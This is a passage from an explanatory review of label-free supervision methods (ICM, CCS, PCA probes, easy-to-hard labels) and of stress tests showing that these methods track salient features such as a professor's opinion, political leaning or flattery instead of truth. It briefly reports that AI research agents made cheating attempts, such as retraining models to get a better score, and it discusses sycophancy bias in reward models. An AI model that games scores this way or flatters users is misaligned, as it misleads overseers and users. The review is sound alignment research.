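No outside group seems to have repeated the search or confirmed the 0.97, although the code and data are public. In Anthropic's next study of automated research, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents trained models to behave better on ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents used public benchmarks to tell whether a method worked, and there was no weak supervisor, so the study has no PGR and doesn't replicate the earlier result.

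Its design addresses some of the earlier weaknesses. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. A separate benchmark was also hidden from them, and another model read their code before each training run. A later review of the logs still flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their best method's score is biased upward because it is the highest of about 150. The same bias applies to the 0.97.

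On all ten problems, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each problem. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one, the result did not generalize. The weak-to-strong agents had optimized a single score on chat preferences across four datasets. Using four datasets gives some protection against this failure, but a search that had to raise PGR on several tasks at once might have found methods that also worked on code or production data.

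In one experiment in the follow-up, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 examples that raised the model's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But an automated audit scored the retrained model after each attempt, so Sonnet 5 could keep whatever worked without having to judge which of the stronger model's answers were better. A weak model that labels preferences has no such feedback, so its mistakes end up in the labels.

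## Stress tests of label-free methods

Label-free methods rely on consistency to tell good labels from bad ones. A year and a half before ICM appeared, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features of a text are as consistent as the truth, so a method that looks for consistency may find one of those features instead.

### Consistent labels that ignore the truth

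One stress test targeted contrast-consistent search (CCS), whose loss is lowest when a probe is certain that one of the answers "Yes" and "No" is right and the other wrong. A probe can reach zero loss by using any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has more than ten words. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for long questions, and the reverse for short ones, its loss is zero even though its output is unrelated to the right answers.

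The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In practice, a probe can use only what the hidden states contain, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it to pick up whatever is most prominent there. To test this, they had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify movie reviews as positive or negative, and they added irrelevant features to the prompts. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the label-free probes classified the reviews correctly only 50% of the time. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell the two words apart perfectly.

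In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced a character named Alice and gave her randomly assigned opinion of each review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinions accurately but predicted the reviews' actual sentiment poorly. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the hidden states contained the right answer.

The Alice experiment is less conclusive than it looks. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which encourages the model to agree with her. The researchers also point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's sentence, rather than her opinion. In a subtler test, the prompt stated that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes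 matched her answers, but two other label-free methods mostly gave correct ones.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem even if they use more consistency rules. A language model has to predict text by people with many different beliefs, so it probably represents what various political groups or cultures would say. Each of those belief systems can satisfy the same rules as the truth. If there were only a few such systems, people could examine them one by one and pick out the model's own knowledge, but the researchers doubt there are so few because models represent a great many features.

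ICM has a partial defense that CCS lacks, because its prompts name the concept to look for. But naming the concept is not always enough. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes on Chinchilla were noticeably more accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt included an instruction to interpret the questions literally. Finding out which wording worked better required correct labels.

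### What the usual benchmarks leave out

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran a broader set of tests. They argue that the usual benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are because real data may differ in three ways:

- Some other feature may be more salient than the truth.
- The training set may be unbalanced, with far more true claims than false ones or the reverse.
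- Some questions may have no definite answer, or none that the model can work out.

Shrivastava and colleagues had already acknowledged that their own comparison of simple methods with ICM avoided all of these difficulties. The new tests used Llama 3.1 base models, which had to answer without reasoning first. Besides bootstrapped few-shot prompting and CCS, Canavan and colleagues tested two other main methods:

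- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** takes the difference between the hidden states for the "True" and "False" versions of each claim, and uses the direction in which these differences vary most as a probe.
- **The easy-to-hard probe** learns from correct labels on an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers then apply it to the hard task.

Bootstrapping stood in for ICM, and the study tested no method that fine-tunes the model, so its results apply to ICM only indirectly.

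The probes also had some help from correct labels. The researchers read the hidden states from the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified math problems. For the label-free probes, they decided which end of the scale meant "true" by checking which choice gave better results. A developer without labels could do neither, so the probes might do worse in practice.

### Features more salient than the truth

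The first dataset used grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then added one irrelevant feature at a time to a randomly chosen solution.

| Added feature | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The user mentions that a professor gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
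| Extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Changed by less than 2 points |

The professor is right half the time, so a method that always agreed with the professor would score 50%. A method that starts at 85% loses 10 points if it follows the professor blindly on 29% of the problems. Most methods therefore seem to have followed the professor fairly often but not always.

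Canavan and colleagues call this feature sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That name is a little harsh. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a grade-school math problem is nearly always correct, so a model that is unsure has good reason to trust it, and the drop in accuracy may partly reflect that trust. But the effect on the labels is the same, and a developer with no correct labels would not notice it.

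ICM would probably have the same weakness. Labels that follow the professor never contradict each other, and they are easy to predict from examples because the model only has to compare two numbers. Suppose the model could predict these labels with 99% probability and correct labels with 80%. With α = 50, each label that followed the professor would lower ICM's score by 0.5 points, compared with 11.2 points for each correct label. The score would therefore favor the professor's labels, though the search might still settle on correct ones because it starts from the model's own idea of "more correct".

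Experiments on two other datasets tested whether the wording of the task can direct a method to the right feature. LIAR contains political statements that fact-checkers have rated for accuracy. In this version, a statement's accuracy was unrelated to its political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. Nearly every method's labels still did when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true, which would explain why the labels matched accuracy poorly, but not why they matched political leaning instead.

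The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains reader comments from news sites, and its salient feature was toxicity. When the task in the prompt was to identify sexually explicit comments, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception. This is mildly encouraging for ICM, which also puts labeled examples in the model's prompt, but bootstrapped prompting failed on LIAR, as did most of the other methods.

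In these tests, most methods followed another concept even though the prompt specified the right one. This differs from ICM's failure on poems about the sun, where the prompt contained no hint of the preference.

### Unbalanced training sets

CCS and PCA are likely to fail on unbalanced data because of their first step. Both methods take the hidden states of all claims that end in "True" and subtract their average from each one, then do the same for claims that end in "False". This removes the difference between the two words. But if every solution in the training set is wrong, every claim that ends in "True" is wrong and every claim that ends in "False" is right, so the subtraction also removes the difference between right and wrong.

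Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0 to 100%, again with the 8-billion-parameter model, and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Compared with a balanced set, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, but about as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The researchers describe the result as surprising. According to the argument about averages, both imbalanced sets should hurt performance, so that argument cannot be the whole explanation. On this task, imbalance was a smaller and less predictable problem than salience.

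### Questions without a definite answer

A good method should give confident labels where it can tell true claims from false ones and uncertain labels elsewhere. To test this, Canavan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Each method scored every claim from low (false) to high (true), so the political opinions should have scored in the middle.

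The measure, called relative confidence, is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from within the math problems:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²),

where G stands for the math scores, P for the political scores and μ for the average of each set. In the invented examples below, correct math solutions always score +2 and incorrect ones −2.

| Scores for political opinions | Relative confidence | Meaning |
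|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% | Uncertain about politics, as intended |
| Half +1, half −1 | 80% | Somewhat confident about politics |
| Half +2, half −2 | 50% | As confident about politics as about math |
| All −4 | 33% | Separates politics from math |

All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60%, although some judged the math well. The best of these reached an AUROC above 0.8, meaning that a correct solution had a more than 80% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one. If the math and political scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the math scores.

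The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly learned to tell math problems from political opinions. This may be an artifact of the test, since the researchers admit that mixing the two is unrealistic and makes them easy to separate. Bootstrapped prompting judged the math well but treated the opinions as facts. According to Canavan and colleagues, it ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct. This failure is more worrying for preference data because the labels consistently matched a political position that nobody had asked for.

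A probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political opinion, did well. The model can therefore distinguish political opinions from the other questions when the training labels mark the difference, but label-free methods have no such labels.

### Ensembles and easy labels

If the most salient feature is not the truth, a less salient one might be, so Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random or principal components. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples. Combining probes has the same limit as a majority vote among weak supervisors, because if most probes partly track a professor's opinion, adding them up strengthens that feature.

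Another version used labels from the easy task, number comparisons, to weight the probes. Each probe's weight was exp(AUROC/0.1), where the AUROC measures how well the probe did on that task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 would get 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. But if 127 of the 128 probes were at 0.6, the one at 0.9 would get only 14% of the total weight. The researchers also trained single probes on the sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy one.

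These remedies sometimes helped, but none was reliable. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that did not follow political leaning on LIAR, but they still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of math and politics, no combination reached a relative confidence of 60%, and the principal-component ensemble that used easy labels also judged the math poorly. Giving every probe in an ensemble equal influence lowered accuracy when a professor's opinion was present. A published correction for salient features, which normalizes clusters of hidden states separately, did not noticeably help CCS or PCA in that test either.

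### From easy examples to hard ones

Labels from easy tasks help only if what the model learns from them carries over to hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this on six benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty β from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))),

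where θ is a model's ability. A model whose ability is 1 above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven Llama and Qwen chat models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on other easy questions but poorly on the harder half. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately across difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly did not. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar limit in reinforcement learning, where models trained on easier problems did not improve on harder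 ones.

These results are evidence against relying on easy labels, but they may be too pessimistic about using them in label-free methods. A tenth of GSM8K is only about 130 questions, which is very little for improving a model that has already had chat training. The study also tested whether models could answer hard questions, whereas a label-free method only needs easy labels to identify which of the model's existing concepts is the right one, which should require less generalization.

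It also matters whether a task is hard for people or for models, because the two differ. For supervision, an easy task is one that people can judge. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between their estimates of difficulty and most human measures, such as school grade. The questions that people can label reliably may therefore include many that are hard for a model. This could explain why a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues, which also used human measures, found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which reward models generalized from easy to hard problems better than the models that answered the problems did.

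Developers can't easily check whether easy labels are good enough on the tasks that matter. Bowkis and colleagues write that developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalizes or a better way to evaluate performance on the hard task. A good enough evaluation method would also reduce the need for easy labels.

### Length and flattery in preference data

Canavan and colleagues tested judgments about truth, politics and toxicity, not human preferences, but they warn that standard preference datasets could make label-free methods look better than they are. The implications for reward models are mostly inferred, although other studies have tested some of them.

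In preference data, the salient feature could be length or flattery. "The longer answer is better" and "the answer that agrees with the user is better" are both consistent rules that are easier to apply than "the more helpful answer is better". The LIAR result suggests that asking for helpfulness would not necessarily stop a model from using one of these rules instead.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such biases by rewriting answers so that they differed mainly in one feature. Four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. On flattery, these reward models were about as biased as people. But three commercial chat models prompted to judge the answers preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with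 about 50% for people. Label-free methods also take their labels from a language model's own judgment, so their labels could favor flattery more than human labels do. However, ICM uses base models, which may favor flattery less than chat models do.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) comes closest to testing whether labels that people did not write favor flattery. The researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, choose between answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then fitted a reward model to these choices with a separate weight for each of several behaviors. The weight for sycophancy was positive, so the reward model scored sycophantic answers higher, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. This is a problem for the proposal to combine ICM with a constitution, because a written principle against flattery may not keep flattery out of the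 labels.

Human labels don't solve the problem either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five existing reward models on questions where each had ranked the correct answer first. Adding a user's suggested answer to the prompt, like the professor's answer in the math test, made all five more likely to prefer the suggested answer. The four newer models were much less affected than the oldest.

Developers can correct a bias once they know about it. The researchers who worked with Gemma refitted their reward model so that undesirable behaviors could not have positive weights. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on extra pairs in which the biased version was always the worse one, which reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a reward model that can no longer rely on length may rely more on flattery or a confident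 tone instead. Correcting for length also has a drawback, because people sometimes prefer a longer answer for good reason.

### Balance and disagreement in preference data

Unbalanced training sets should matter least for reward models. ICM presents each pair of answers in both directions, so exactly half of the claims are true. Imbalance could become a problem again if a model had to judge single answers, for instance to find a few harmful ones among thousands of harmless ones.

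Questions without a definite answer are common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Most of the disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear prompts, not mistakes. About 40% arose at least partly because annotators preferred different amounts of detail.

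Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models preferred one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made the models less confident overall but did not fix this. Reward models that predicted a range of opinions instead of a single score were better at recognizing divisive pairs, but training them required several human labels per pair.

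A label-free method has no record of who disagreed, so it would probably label divisive pairs by whatever rule was most natural to the model, as bootstrapped prompting did with the political opinions. Anthropic's label-free assistant trained faster, which might mean that self-generated labels contain fewer close calls than human ones. If so, the resulting reward model could be even more confident on pairs where people disagree. No study has tested this, and experiments on the public version of HelpSteer2 would probably not show it, because that version leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

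A developer could test a label-free reward model for length bias or flattery with rewritten answers like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, and use a small set of human votes to see where people disagree. This works only for features that someone already suspects and that people can recognize. Canavan and colleagues are more concerned about features that people cannot detect, because a reward model's reliance on one could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.
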